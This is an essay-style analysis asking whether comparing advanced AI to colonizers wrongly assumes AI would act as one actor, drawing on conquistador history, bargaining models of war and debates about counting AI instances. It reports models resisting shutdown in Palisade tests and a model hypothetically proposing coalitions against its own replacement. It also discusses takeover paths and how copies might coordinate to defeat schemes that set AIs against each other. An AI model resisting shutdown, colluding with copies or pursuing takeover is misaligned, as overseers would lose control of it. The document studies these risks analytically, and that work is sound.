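# Is advanced AI comparable to one colonizing power? Divided colonizers and the assumption of a single AI actor

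## The colonial comparison in arguments about AI risk

The colonial comparison is an argument about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). It likens future AI systems to the European powers that colonized the Americas, Africa, Asia and Australia, and humanity to the peoples who already lived there. Writers use it to argue that a people can lose their land, their government and often their lives to newcomers with better weapons or organization, even when the newcomers are few. Some use it to forecast how AI systems would treat humans, while others use it only as evidence that a small force can overpower a large society.

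Colonizers were divided. Rival states fought each other overseas, chartered companies waged their own wars, and settlers and missionaries pursued aims that their home governments did not always share. Yet people who compare AI to colonizers often describe it as a single newcomer with a single will. The *unity premise* is the assumption, stated or implied, that advanced AI systems would deal with humanity as one actor. This assumption matters in practice because some people take comfort from the prospect of rival AIs that check one another, while others answer that colonizers conquered despite their rivalries.

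A closely related comparison, between AI and arriving aliens, involves a single civilization with no rivals. In a 2014 passage quoted in Lit Hub's *If Planet Death Doesn't Get Us, an AI Superintelligence Most Certainly Will*, Stephen Hawking asked readers to imagine a message from "a superior alien civilization" announcing its arrival.

A different literature calls technology companies or their data practices colonial, with humans as the colonizers. The historian William Dalrymple compared Big Tech with the East India Company in a 2026 New York Times essay, which DT Next also ran as *How the world’s most powerful company was dismantled*. *AIgemony* (Bahrami, 2025) argues that AI is not itself an agent but may help dominant human groups to become colonizers. These claims could hold even if no AI system ever had aims of its own, so they neither depend on the comparison between AI systems and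 conquerors nor support it.

### Models, instances, misalignment and takeover

A *model* is a very large network of numbers that developers have trained on data, and it counts as one model however many people use it. An *instance* is one running copy of a model, with its own task and its own context (the instructions and material it works from). Since one model can run as many instances at once, the number of "AIs" depends heavily on whether one counts models or instances. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, speaking to Luisa Rodriguez, estimated that a few companies running their best models "in a million copies" would amount to about ten minds.

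A *misaligned* system has aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Misalignment can arise because developers do not write a model's goals into it. The philosopher Simon Goldstein explains in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that the model acquires them indirectly in training, where the reward may not match what the designers wanted, and that a goal that looked right in training may produce different behavior in new situations. *Takeover* means that AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. Holden Karnofsky's *AI could defeat all of us combined* considers the extreme form, a defeat in which people "could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained".

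### The argument in four steps

Spelled out, the forecasting version of the comparison runs like this:

1. When European colonizers reached other continents, a stronger society met weaker ones.
2. The stronger society mostly dispossessed the weaker ones, taking land, labor and self-government, where it could have settled for trade.
3. Advanced AI will stand to humanity as the stronger society stood to the weaker ones.
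4. So humanity should expect dispossession.

The conclusion is at best probable. An analogy supports its conclusion only as far as the two cases share whatever produced the result, and here they must be alike in aims as well as power. AI systems might far exceed human abilities and still leave people alone if they had no use for anything people hold. Colonizers sought silver, spices, land and converts, and language models do not evidently pursue any of these. The usual answer is *instrumental convergence*, an idea Goldstein takes from earlier writers. On this view, more power, autonomy and resources help a system achieve whatever goal it has, and a system that gathers them will come into conflict with people who want them too. This answer makes conflict more likely but does not establish how it would end.

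The comparison's wording introduces the assumption of a single actor. "A stronger society" summarizes what a great many Europeans did over several centuries, often at cross purposes. That summary is harmless because one can add up what the conquered peoples lost without deciding whether anybody planned it all. But "advanced AI" is the subject of a prediction, where it matters whether the term refers to one actor or many. The switch from many actors to one is easy to miss. James Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented* discusses the several European states that divided Africa by negotiation, then two sentences later discusses one misaligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human).

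The claim that AI would dispossess humanity could mean that many systems, each acting independently, would together have that effect. It could also mean that a single agent would do it, in which case it makes sense to ask what that agent wants, whether it would keep a bargain and how it would respond to a threat. This second reading allows much more specific predictions, but it assumes that AI acts as a single agent. The first reading doesn't need that assumption, though its proponents must explain why uncoordinated systems would dispossess humanity rather than reach a stalemate.

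### Kokotajlo's three conquistadors

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, has a more modest purpose than the four-step argument. He was arguing against a simple picture of takeover that he described that June in a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. In that picture, an AI appears in a laboratory with almost no money or hardware, so it could win only with a god-like advantage, enough to outmatch the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo thinks the conquistadors are counterexamples. He warned readers that he was not a historian and had not studied the cases in detail.

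Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, facing an empire of several million. In May 1521 he began the final assault on its capital, Tenochtitlan, with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and a plague. He approached the emperor with promises of peace, took him hostage and ruled through him. The Spaniards later ruled through puppets, and by 1572 their dominance was complete. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with a thousand or so European soldiers, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513 to shut out other traders. In several of his battles the enemy had more cannon than he did. His case is weaker support for the forecast that AI will fully dispossess humans, because he wanted the ports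 and left the large empires standing.

Kokotajlo thinks better ships, armor and cannon explain part of this. But he doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and left, even though they would have known the country far better than Cortés did. As a non-expert, he guesses that the missing factor is diplomatic and strategic cunning. He traces this cunning to experience, since the Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands and the Portuguese had spent more than a century taking ports and building forts along the African coast.

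He concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world with a minuscule share of its resources, very little information at the start, and technology and cunning that are "better but not that much better", even while divided among themselves. A small AI might therefore take over "in mildly favorable circumstances". This argument concerns only what is possible, not whether AI systems would want to conquer anyone or how often such an attempt would succeed, so it supports the forecast of dispossession less than a casual reader might suppose.

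It is hard to tell from three successes how often such attempts succeed. Kokotajlo acknowledged this problem, but replied that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two biggest in the Americas, so there were few comparable empires that others could have failed to conquer. He also guessed that a third such conqueror must have lived at about that time, looked for one, and found Afonso, whom he had not heard of before the morning he began writing. This correct guess gives his argument some support, but a search for another successful conqueror would not reveal failed ones. When a listener at the June talk asked about failures, he mentioned perhaps half a dozen to a dozen parties that wandered around the Americas and starved, and supposed that some attempts on India had also failed.

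The main objection, raised by Matthew Barnett and other readers, was that smallpox and other Old World infections accounted for much of the conquest. Kokotajlo replied that disease had no part in Afonso's success, and that even a 90 percent loss of strength is only a tenfold loss, while the invaders took on societies thousands of times their size. Barnett argued that a society that loses nine people in ten also loses its chain of command and is hardly a civilization any longer. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat to his conclusion: "In times of chaos & disruption, at least." Later, after reading "three giant history books on the subject", he withdrew the caveat and declared his original claims correct, in a two-sentence note that gives no particulars. Keeping the caveat still seems safer for Mexico and Peru, since epidemics recur throughout his own summaries of both conquests; only Afonso's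 campaign supports the conclusion without it.

### "United in the ways that mattered"

The conquerors' quarrels astonished Kokotajlo. Cortés invaded Mexico in defiance of his superiors and had to defeat the force they sent to arrest him. Pizarro ended up in a civil war with fellow conquistadors while he was still conquering Peru. Afonso fought some Portuguese traitors, took Malacca against the orders of a rival commander, and lost his position when rivals at home maneuvered against him. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler found the split among the invaders, backed one side against the other and came out on top, as the invaders did with the locals.

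He thinks cunning is part of the answer, but that the answer is "mostly other things". He adds in parentheses that the conquistadors "presumably were united in the ways that mattered". He expects AI systems to be good at coordinating, and thinks they could conquer the world "even while competing fiercely with each other".

His guess that the conquistadors were united in the ways that mattered may well be right, but he never says which ways those were. Without that detail, the guess fits any outcome, because one can always say after the fact that the winners were united in the ways that mattered. To make the guess useful in a forecast, he would have to specify the kind of unity beforehand. It could be a shared refusal to help locals against fellow Spaniards, or allegiance to the same king. These are quite different, and an AI system might have an equivalent of one but not the other.

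Kokotajlo's talk adds a mechanism that requires fairly little unity. He describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A would-be ruler starts small, offers a better Schelling point (an option people settle on because each expects the others to settle on it) than rival claimants do, and defeats them one at a time. Each victory brings allies for the next battle, and these can include the beaten rival.

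A commenter on the talk objected to treating the natives as "an undifferentiated mass". They were mutually hostile peoples looking for allies against one another, and for years after the conquest the Spaniards worked through existing local elites and tribute systems. The objection also applies to the AI case, since humanity is no more a single party than the natives were.

On this account, a takeover needs one capable actor to start it and followers, some of whom can be people. Kokotajlo sketches a war between humans and "humans-with-AI-advisers" in which the side with advisers wins and the advisers somehow end up in charge. He also imagines a world full of lesser AIs, most of them under human control, in which one somewhat better system prevails. AI systems as a class do not form a side in either scenario.

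### AI and humanity as two parties

Goldstein, by contrast, deliberately models two sides. He considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can substitute for human labor across a wide range of the economy. He assumes these systems have goals that conflict with humanity's, can reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. Far stronger systems would not need to bargain, and he compares them to people who step on anthills.

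The model comes from political science, mainly from James Fearon's 1995 work. Two parties, A and B, divide a pot of resources of size 1. War destroys a fraction *d* of the pot, and the winner takes the rest. A wins with probability *p*, so A can expect *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting and B can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). If the odds are even and war destroys a fifth of the pot, each side expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Both are then better off with any peaceful split that gives A more than 0.4 and less than 0.6. In general, the range of such splits has width *d*.

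War between rational parties thus needs a special explanation, and Goldstein considers three especially likely between AIs and humans. The parties may disagree about *p*, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and there is no record of such wars. AI power may also grow so quickly that humans cannot trust today's bargain to last. The two sides may also lack the shared landmarks, such as borders or the line between soldiers and civilians, that help human enemies limit a war.

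All of this depends on there being two decision-makers, with one *p* and someone on each side who can accept an offer. Goldstein says he leaves out causes of war that come from competition among special interests within a state. He does address the objection that AI systems have no government and so could not coordinate well enough to threaten anyone. He replies that they might build one gradually, starting with strikes at companies that employ AI workers, then moving to pooled research funds, procedures for collective decisions, and eventually police forces and taxes. He adds that they might instead fight without a government, like rebels in a civil war or poorly coordinated guerrillas. He holds that his analysis covers a lone superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical agents, and a union of different AIs, because the structure of the agents matters less than "the structures of the game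 they are playing".

A tightly governed union of AIs can perhaps accept an offer and keep to it, but scattered guerrilla AIs cannot, because a settlement with some of them leaves the rest free to go on fighting. No single *p* describes the guerrillas' chances either. They may be a real danger, and may even be harder to make peace with, which would support Goldstein's pessimism, but showing this would require a model with more than two players.

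### Who assumes unity, and how

The criticism that the colonial comparison assumes a single, unified actor applies to Hawking's image and to Goldstein's model, with the qualifications Goldstein makes himself. It does not apply to Kokotajlo, who made the conquerors' infighting part of his case. Other writers are harder to classify, because an author can rely on a unified actor without taking that unity for granted.

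In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Karnofsky asks what would happen if humans, "for some weird reason", kept designing AI systems that coordinate with each other to overthrow humanity. He answers that a population of such systems, with human-like skills and in numbers comparable to ours, would be a civilization-level problem. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined*, objects that this assumes AI systems able to "coordinate fluidly" across their whole population. It does, but Karnofsky explicitly presents coordination as a supposition, and a reader who doubts it can still accept his conditional claim. The objection is fair against anyone who repeats his conclusion without that condition.

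The economist Robin Hanson says Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most prominent writers on AI risk, claims that all AGIs "naturally coordinate to merge into a single system". Hanson calls this quite implausible in a passage quoted in a discussion of his *Why Not Wait on AI Risk*. If Hanson describes the view correctly, Yudkowsky is predicting how AGIs would behave. That prediction needs evidence about AI systems, which the history of the conquistadors cannot provide.

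The case for AI risk can also begin without any claim about AI systems as a group. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, outlines the standard argument that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, then lists the gaps she sees in that argument. Her outline opens with the claim that if people build superhuman AI systems, "any given system is likely to be 'goal-directed'". Because this claim is about individual systems, someone who accepts it can expect each system to have a different goal, and can worry about each of them without assuming that they would ever take the same side.

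## What makes many actors count as one

People who call the Spanish or AI systems "one actor" can mean any of four things. *Shared aims* means a single outcome would satisfy every member of the group. *Single command* means one person or body decides and the rest obey. *Coordination without command* means the members adjust their actions to one another's without anyone directing them. A *common interest against a third party* means all of them gain when the same outsider loses.

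An army of mercenaries has a single command, but nothing else may unite it. The soldiers march where the general sends them, but they fight for pay rather than to take the city, and those paid by the month may be glad if the siege drags on. Two rival clothing firms in one town have a common interest in lower wages for their workers, but they have different owners, their managers may never speak, and each would like to ruin the other. Their common interest doesn't ensure that wages fall, because either firm can lure away the other's best workers by paying a little more.

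People leaving a theatre coordinate without anyone directing them, by slowing down, taking turns at the doors and spreading out between the exits. But they do not share an aim, because each wants to get out himself and would not be satisfied if a stranger got out in his place. Philosophers call such aims indexical. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a law article on liability for AI agents, gives the example of a climber who wants to reach the top of Kilimanjaro and is not satisfied when a friend does. By contrast, two donors who pay to restore the same cathedral share an aim even if they have never heard of each other, because either would be content if the other paid for all of it.

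A *unified actor* is a group whose members share aims, or obey one decision, closely enough that an observer can predict the group's conduct as if it were one agent. The theatre crowd is also predictable, as traffic is, but no one could bargain with it. Members with a common interest would welcome the same outcomes, but none of them will necessarily work for those outcomes. *Division* is a lack of shared aims, shared command or coordinated action within a side, so a side can be divided in one way and united in another. Kokotajlo's guess that the conquistadors were united in the ways that mattered could refer to any of the four senses.

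### Groups that form judgments of their own

Philosophers who study group agency ask when a group is an agent in its own right. Christian List, in *Collective Wisdom*, contrasts organized groups with a random crowd of pedestrians in a town centre, which is too loosely connected to be an agent. A group agent has to form judgments as a group, so it needs a structure for producing them, such as a voting procedure or rules for deliberation. Expert panels and courts with several judges have such structures.

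Voting is a less reliable way to form a group judgment than it looks. Suppose that three judges hear a breach-of-contract case. The law makes the defendant liable if, and only if, he did a certain thing and had an obligation not to do it. The judges vote as follows:

| | Did he do it? | Was he obliged not to? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
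| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's views are consistent, but the majority's findings together contradict the law that all three judges accept. By two votes to one on each question, the court finds that the defendant did it, that he was obliged not to, and that he is not liable.

Philosophers call this the doctrinal paradox or discursive dilemma. List and Pettit (2004) explain in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that it illustrates a general theorem they had proved two years earlier. No procedure for combining people's judgments on connected questions can meet a few modest conditions and always produce consistent results. The conditions are roughly that the procedure accepts any consistent set of individual views, counts all members equally and settles every question by the same rule.

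A court can avoid this problem by giving up the last condition. If the judges vote only on the two premises and derive the verdict from them, the court holds the defendant liable although two of the three judges think he isn't. If they vote only on the verdict, the court finds him not liable, but no majority supports any reason for that verdict.

Because its members accept the procedure, a court that votes on the premises can thus hold a position that most of them reject. A group can therefore be a unified actor while its members disagree about a great deal, but it can quickly stop being one if they no longer accept the results. The union of AIs that Goldstein imagines would need a procedure like this, and its members would have to keep accepting it.

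### States as single players

Much of the study of international relations makes the *unitary-actor assumption*, which treats a state as one decision-maker with one set of preferences and sets aside how it reaches decisions. Under this assumption, "Moscow" can want something, weigh the drawbacks and choose. Fearon's model of war, which Goldstein applies to AI, has one such player on each side.

The political scientist Graham Allison attacked this assumption in *Essence of Decision* (1971), which explains the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 in three ways. The first treats each government as a rational individual. The second treats it as a collection of large organizations that mostly follow their routines. The third treats its actions as the result of bargaining among officials who hold different posts and want different things.

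The Soviet plan to put missiles in Cuba relied on secrecy, yet Soviet crews built the sites without camouflage, where American spy planes could photograph them. A single rational planner is unlikely to have chosen this. Allison's organizational explanation is that the crews built the sites the way they always had at home, where they didn't need to hide them. He treats the American naval blockade as a product of arguments among the president's advisers, several of whom had first wanted an air strike.

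The criticism has limits. President Kennedy had chosen most of those advisers and could overrule them, so he set the bounds of their bargaining. A model with a separate player for every office also soon becomes too complicated to use for prediction. The unitary-actor assumption works fairly well when the *factions* inside a state (sets of people who act together against others on their own side) agree on the goal and differ only about the method, but it works badly when the outcome depends on which faction gets its way. For example, treating Spain as one actor would seldom mislead someone who asked whether a Spanish expedition was dangerous to the people in its path. To judge whether Spain would keep a captain's promise, however, they would have to know who the captain was and who could overrule him.

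### Principals and agents

A single commander seldom has as much control in practice as on paper. Economists call the party that gives a task the *principal* and the party that carries it out the *agent*. A principal-agent problem arises when the two have different interests and the principal cannot easily check what the agent does.

A trading company wants profits for its shareholders, but its clerk on another continent wants to come home rich, and the company cannot see everything he does. Suppose he can make 40 pounds a year by trading on his own account, but would lose a post worth 100 pounds to him if the company found out. If the company catches one cheat in five, cheating costs him 20 pounds on average and brings him 40, so he cheats. To stop him, the company must catch more than two cheats in five or make the post worth more than 200 pounds to him.

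Slow communication is a separate difficulty that would remain even if the clerk reported everything honestly. In the age of sail, a letter between London and Bengal took roughly half a year, so directors might not hear of a war they would have opposed until it was over. They had to give their men in India wide discretion beforehand, which made hidden action easier.

Arbel and colleagues argue that people who use AI agents face the same problem as employers. Wal-Mart cannot detect every employee's bad intentions or watch every move. Someone who deploys an AI agent cannot know its goals exactly either, because they depend on its training, the provider's standing instructions, the user's request and the circumstances in which it works. Checking every step would take more effort than the agent saves. In practice, they write, most software engineers let the system finish and intervene only if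 the result is unsatisfactory. Distance no longer delays messages, but people can still learn of events late, because an AI agent can take many actions before a person has read about the first.

The problem can also arise between AI systems. An instance that hands out subtasks to other instances is their principal, and it faces the same risk of hidden action if their aims differ from its own. The size of that risk depends on how far copies of a model share aims.

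### How many AIs are there?

Arbel and colleagues open their article with a story set in 2030, in which a user lets an AI agent improve a home internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and works with a crowd of cheap open-source agents. Soon the home network is using a defense contractor's network without permission. It is unclear how many AI actors did this.

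Their answer is to group AI systems by their goals, which they illustrate with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna does not deter Betty, so the law has to treat the twins as two agents. But if each is happy as long as *one* of them gets what she wants, they act as a single agent, and the law must punish both. Likewise, a concession to one AI instance secures peace with a second only if the second is satisfied by the first one's gain.

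Some purposes do not require counting individuals. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that people can clone AI systems, fork them (split one into several) or move them between machines, and considers measuring total computation instead. That total may help estimate how much thinking AI systems do, but it cannot be used to tell whether they are on the same side.

**One instance over time.** A single conversation may run on computers in several cities, and the provider may switch models partway through. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers argues that the user is talking to a virtual entity tied to the conversation's thread of memory, rather than to the model or the hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* explains the idea with an Amazon shopping cart, which remains one cart even though machines around the world maintain it.

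The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything persists through a conversation. He thinks that only the transcript and the similarity of the model's weights (the numbers set by training) connect one step of the computation with the next. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) reply in *Where is the Mind?* that much more carries over. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token it stores internal information that later steps use. Llama 3 70B, which is far smaller than the leading models, has 80 layers, each with 8 channels for information from each earlier token. After 100 tokens, the next step therefore draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 channels.

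They also ran a small experiment on whether this stored information maintains a character. They gave another model, Qwen 3 32B, a conversation in which its replies had drifted away from the usual assistant and towards claims of being conscious. They then altered the information stored from those replies but not the text. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the model always answered that it was a "ghost in the machine" with the original information, and that it was a language model with the altered information. This preliminary result gives some support to the idea that an instance stays in character partly by drawing on its own past states.

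The experiment also shows how an instance can lose its original character, since that conversation began with the ordinary assistant. Beckmann and Butlin discuss whether such a shift replaces one mind with another or changes a single mind, as a brain injury changed the railroad worker Phineas Gage without making him a different man. The instance's aims may also change before the conversation ends, which matters more than that question to someone who has made a bargain with it.

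**All instances of one model.** Jan Kulveit's *The Pando Problem* (2025) is named after a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that grow from one root system. The grove is one organism in some respects, but someone can cut down one tree without felling the rest. Kulveit thinks human individuality is a poor guide to AI systems, and that their individuality is often more like that of plants.

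Instances of one model have the same weights, and therefore much the same dispositions, but they usually don't share memories. If two users give two instances conflicting news, one instance may believe what the other denies. Beckmann and Butlin accept this and still take seriously the view that all instances with the same persona (a stable character that the model adopts) are one mind. They think the main objection to this view is that no memories or intentions pass between instances.

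AI instances with identical dispositions may still have different aims, because their aims may be indexical, meaning defined relative to each instance's own situation. If one instance wants to fix its own user's program and another wants to finish its own user's essay, they have no aim in common, though each would do exactly what the other does if they changed places. They would share an aim if both wanted their model to survive, or if both wanted the same particular state of the world.

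A little evidence on this point comes from Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior. It told models that the computer held their only copy and that after a shutdown they would "never run again". Arbel and colleagues report that models which already resisted shutdown then did so more often, and infer that at least some models care about their copies. The inference is shaky because the message also made the shutdown sound more final, which alone may have increased resistance.

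Copies might coordinate without shared memory or messages. Kulveit describes a system that predicts what another system with similar training will do. The prediction is also evidence about what the first system will do. Under evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news about the outcome, this evidence can become a reason to act the same way. This works best when the instances face the same situation and know it. Different instructions or information weaken the inference.

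Kulveit takes this as a practical warning about safety schemes that set AI systems against each other. He suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making the hands fence. A real fight is hard because each hand "knows" too much about the other, but a staged one is easy. A reader's comment on the post, which the AI model Claude wrote from the reader's notes, adds that a model trained to divide tasks among its own instances may learn to treat each as part of a larger agent. The comment compares the instances to the two halves of a split brain, which keep cooperating after surgeons cut the connection between them. Both analogies make coordination between copies easier to imagine, but neither can establish how often it would happen.

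**All models of one developer.** Kulveit suggests that a series of models that keeps its name and character through successive updates could also count as one individual. The AI company Anthropic describes a language model as able to simulate a vast range of characters, including the familiar assistant. Kulveit thinks developers could probably train a different model to take on an existing character with decent fidelity, so the character's aims might outlast any one set of weights.

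But models from one developer can also conflict. A model that tries to preserve its present goals has a reason to resist being replaced. When Kulveit asked Claude Opus how it might respond to being replaced by an AI trained to promote militaristic nationalism, its suggestions included coordinating with other systems that shared its ethical commitments. This alliance would be based on shared values rather than a shared developer. The case was hypothetical, and Opus doubted that it could carry out its ideas.

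A developer does have single command of its models, since it can retrain, restrict or switch them off. But that command belongs to people, and the models act as one under it only while they obey. In a takeover they would have stopped obeying, so they would need some other source of unity to act as one.

No one commands every AI system, but Kulveit thinks it may sometimes be useful to speak of "the AIs" acting on the world, because most leading models are designed and trained in similar ways, on overlapping data. He compares them to a fungal network, which grows and finds food without any center.

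He also compares them to European colonizers. Explorers, traders and settlers often acted without coordinating or consciously sharing goals, he writes, yet together they transformed continents because they had similar incentives and assumptions and believed in their right to expand. This version of the colonial comparison does not need the unity premise, but it shows less about coordination than Kulveit's use of it suggests. Settlers who each took a farm would push a frontier forward even if they ignored one another, because many similar choices add up.

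AI systems would have a common interest against humanity only if they all stood to gain from human losses. A system whose aims its users endorse would not gain from them, so a common interest would require widespread misalignment. People also disagree about whether "all AIs" is a useful category.

Laws could also turn AI systems that are now divided into unified actors. Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation" that people would own and AI systems would run. Because the systems would need the corporation's money and computing power for their own goals, the systems in charge would have reason to share control only with those whose goals matched theirs, and badly organized corporations would go out of business. Courts would then have a definite party to hold responsible. The proposal has a drawback for anyone who counts on AI systems remaining divided, since it rewards the systems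 for finding others with the same goals and organizing with them.

### Four cases compared

The East India Company was a *company-state*, a chartered trading company with government powers such as making war and treaties. The table compares it with the Spanish Crown, Cortés's army and a fleet of AI copies, which is many instances of one model deployed by one operator. The colonial entries are broad judgments, and the first two cover long periods.

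| | Shared aims | Single command | Coordination without command | Common interest against a third party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Spanish Crown** | Partial: officials wanted revenue, converts and royal authority, but ranked them differently | Strong in law, weak at a distance: officials overseas could suspend a royal order while professing obedience | Some: officials and settlers made local arrangements of their own | Strong against rival European powers; mixed towards native peoples, whose tribute the Crown needed |
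| **East India Company** | Partial: shareholders wanted dividends, and many employees wanted private fortunes | Formal command in London, with wide discretion in India | Considerable: employees formed private trading partnerships | Strong against rival traders; mixed towards Indian rulers, to whom some employees lent money |
| **Cortés's army** | Weak: each Spaniard wanted his own share of the gold, and native allies had their own political aims | Fairly strong over the Spaniards, though some plotted against Cortés; allied forces kept their own leaders | Considerable between the Spaniards and their allies, who negotiated as separate parties | Strong against the Aztec rulers until Tenochtitlan fell |
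| **Fleet of AI copies** | Uncertain: similar dispositions, but possibly a separate aim for each instance's own task | Strong while the copies obey the operator or an instance in charge | Plausible even without messages, if copies can predict one another | None by default; possible if the copies are misaligned in the same way |

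## What the colonizers wanted and where they clashed

Historians of empire have also argued about whether "the colonizer" was one actor. In *Tensions of Empire* (1997), Frederick Cooper and Ann Laura Stoler collected essays that treat the colonizers' quarrels as important. The book grew out of a Wenner-Gren Foundation symposium, which the foundation says was partly about "the competing agendas of different Europeans in the colonies". One contributor, the anthropologist John Comaroff, found three rival models of colonial rule in nineteenth-century South Africa. British officials wanted order and trade at little expense. Boer settlers, mostly of Dutch descent, wanted land and the power to make Africans work it. Protestant missionaries wanted to turn Africans into Christian farmers, and accused the Boers of enslaving them.

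Much the same parties existed in other colonies. Ministers in the *metropole* (the home government and society of a colonizing power) wanted revenue, security against rivals and rank among states from their colonies, but they did not always want more territory. The historian John S. Galbraith, in *The “Turbulent Frontier” as a Factor in British Expansion* (1960), describes nineteenth-century British policy as increasingly made by businessmen who thought colonies should pay their own way. The empire still grew, which Galbraith attributes to governors who sent troops across troubled borders to restore order and so acquired new borders with trouble on the far side. Ministers heard about it afterwards and had to choose between paying for the new territory and ordering a retreat.

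Companies existed to pay dividends. *Outsourcing Empire* (Phillips and Sharman, 2020) argues that company-states did more than sovereign states to drive European expansion from the seventeenth century onwards. A review in Asian Review of Books points out that a publicly traded company was India's overlord until the eve of the American Civil War. Another reviewer, Oliver Krause, objects that the book is more about the company-state than about the empire, so it doesn't settle whether such companies acted on an empire's behalf. Many of a company's overseas employees, known as its servants, sought private fortunes.

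Settlers wanted land and labor, and these aims conflicted. A mine owner or planter needed the local people alive and nearby, while a farmer whose family did the work might prefer them gone. Missionaries wanted converts and often tried to protect them from settlers, whose violence and liquor undid the mission's work. But many missionaries also acquired land or native labor for themselves.

Some of these quarrels mattered far more to the colonized than others. Two Spaniards who fight over a village's tribute have a dispute over shares, because they agree about what the villagers owe and disagree only about who collects it. A friar who wants to free the villagers from forced labor has a conflict of aim with both men. A rough test for telling the two kinds apart is to ask what would have happened to the villagers if the losing side had won. Many colonial disputes were a mixture of both, and some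 changed from one kind into the other over time.

### Peru: the king keeps his authority and gives up his reform

In Spanish America the conquerors' main reward was the *encomienda*, a grant of the tribute and labor of a group of Indians. Its holder, the *encomendero*, was supposed to protect them and have them taught Christianity. Bartolomé de Las Casas, a Dominican friar who had once been a conquistador and encomendero, spent decades denouncing what the system did to the Indians. The encyclopedia article *New Laws of 1542* credits his lobbying with influencing Charles V (Charles I of Spain) to issue the laws.

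Under the laws reproduced in the Internet Modern History Sourcebook's *The New Laws of the Indies, 1542*, nobody could enslave an Indian from then on for any reason, including rebellion. Viceroys, governors, treasury officials, bishops, monasteries and hospitals had to surrender their Indians to the Crown at once, which shows how many of the Indians' official protectors were living off them. Nobody could grant a new encomienda, and when an encomendero died, his Indians would pass to the Crown. In Peru, the men most to blame for the recent civil war between Francisco Pizarro and his former partner Diego de Almagro would also lose their Indians.

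This was a conflict over aims for Las Casas, but for the king it was partly a dispute over who received the tribute, since the Indians he took from the encomenderos would now pay it to him. He set aside part of the tribute from confiscated Indians in Mexico to support early conquerors who had received none.

Peru's first viceroy, Blasco Núñez Vela, arrived in 1544 determined to enforce the laws strictly. One town council after another asked Gonzalo Pizarro, Francisco's brother, to lead the opposition. According to *Viceroy Blasco Núñez Vela, encomenderos and expenses for the pacification of Peru*, the viceroy spent more than 80,000 pesos of royal money on an army that never fought, because the people around him betrayed him. The judges of the new royal court in Lima, whose duty was to support him, put him on a ship to Spain before Gonzalo had entered the city, according to the encyclopedia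 article *Pizarro, Gonzalo (c. 1506–1548)*. The viceroy escaped, raised another force in the north, and died in battle against the rebels near Quito in January 1546. Gonzalo ruled Peru for the next two years while claiming to do so in the king's name.

Charles had already given way by the time the viceroy died. Bataillon, in *The Pizarrist Rebellion*, dates the king's main concession to 1545, when he revoked the law that would have phased out the encomienda. The colonists in Mexico got this concession without a war. The royal inspector there had let them send deputies to court, and they recruited the heads of the missionary orders to plead for them. Las Casas, by then Bishop of Chiapas, ordered priests to refuse the sacraments to anyone who would not free his Indian slaves. His own clergy and congregation forced him out. A fellow Dominican who tried the same in Nicaragua stayed at his post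 and was later assassinated. The clergy were thus divided among themselves over Indian labor, as well as in conflict with the settlers.

To recover Peru, Charles sent a priest, Pedro de la Gasca, without an army. Gasca brought news of the repeal, authority to pardon rebels and, according to *Pedro de la Gasca*, sheets of parchment blank except for the king's signature, which let him make binding royal promises without waiting for a reply from Charles. Gonzalo made 63 leading colonists sign a refusal of the pardon, but most of them had joined Gasca within six months.

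Historians explain the desertions differently. Bataillon stresses the prestige of the monarchy and the colonists' discovery that the king no longer threatened their privileges. Escudero Villanueva (2020), in *El ocaso de los conquistadores*, puts more weight on money. Gonzalo held his followers together by handing out Indians, cash and offices. Recent expeditions into Chile and the Amazon forests had found little, so anyone who wanted an encomienda had to get one that another Spaniard already held. Meanwhile, the war used up the Indian labor that made encomiendas valuable. The two explanations are largely compatible, because once the king had let the encomenderos keep their Indians, Gonzalo was doing them more harm than the king was. In 1548 Gasca defeated what remained of Gonzalo's army near Cuzco and had him executed.

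So the settlers overruled the king on what Spaniards could take from the Indians, but they lost the dispute over who could authorize it. After Gasca's victory, only the Crown could assign Indians to Spaniards, which Bataillon regards as the clearest result of that victory.

Indian tribute was the revolt's main source of money. Escudero Villanueva describes Andean chiefs organizing porters, food and water for the rebels, while another Indian leader warned the viceroy that Gonzalo was approaching. Bataillon cites a witness who estimated that the lowlands lost more than half of their people in the war, probably three-fifths. Gonzalo reminded his men that without the Indians "this country is nothing". In 1545 the rebel-held town of Huamanga forbade residents to leave without permission, so that they would not mistreat the natives. The rule gave the natives some protection, but the people who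 imposed it needed their labor.

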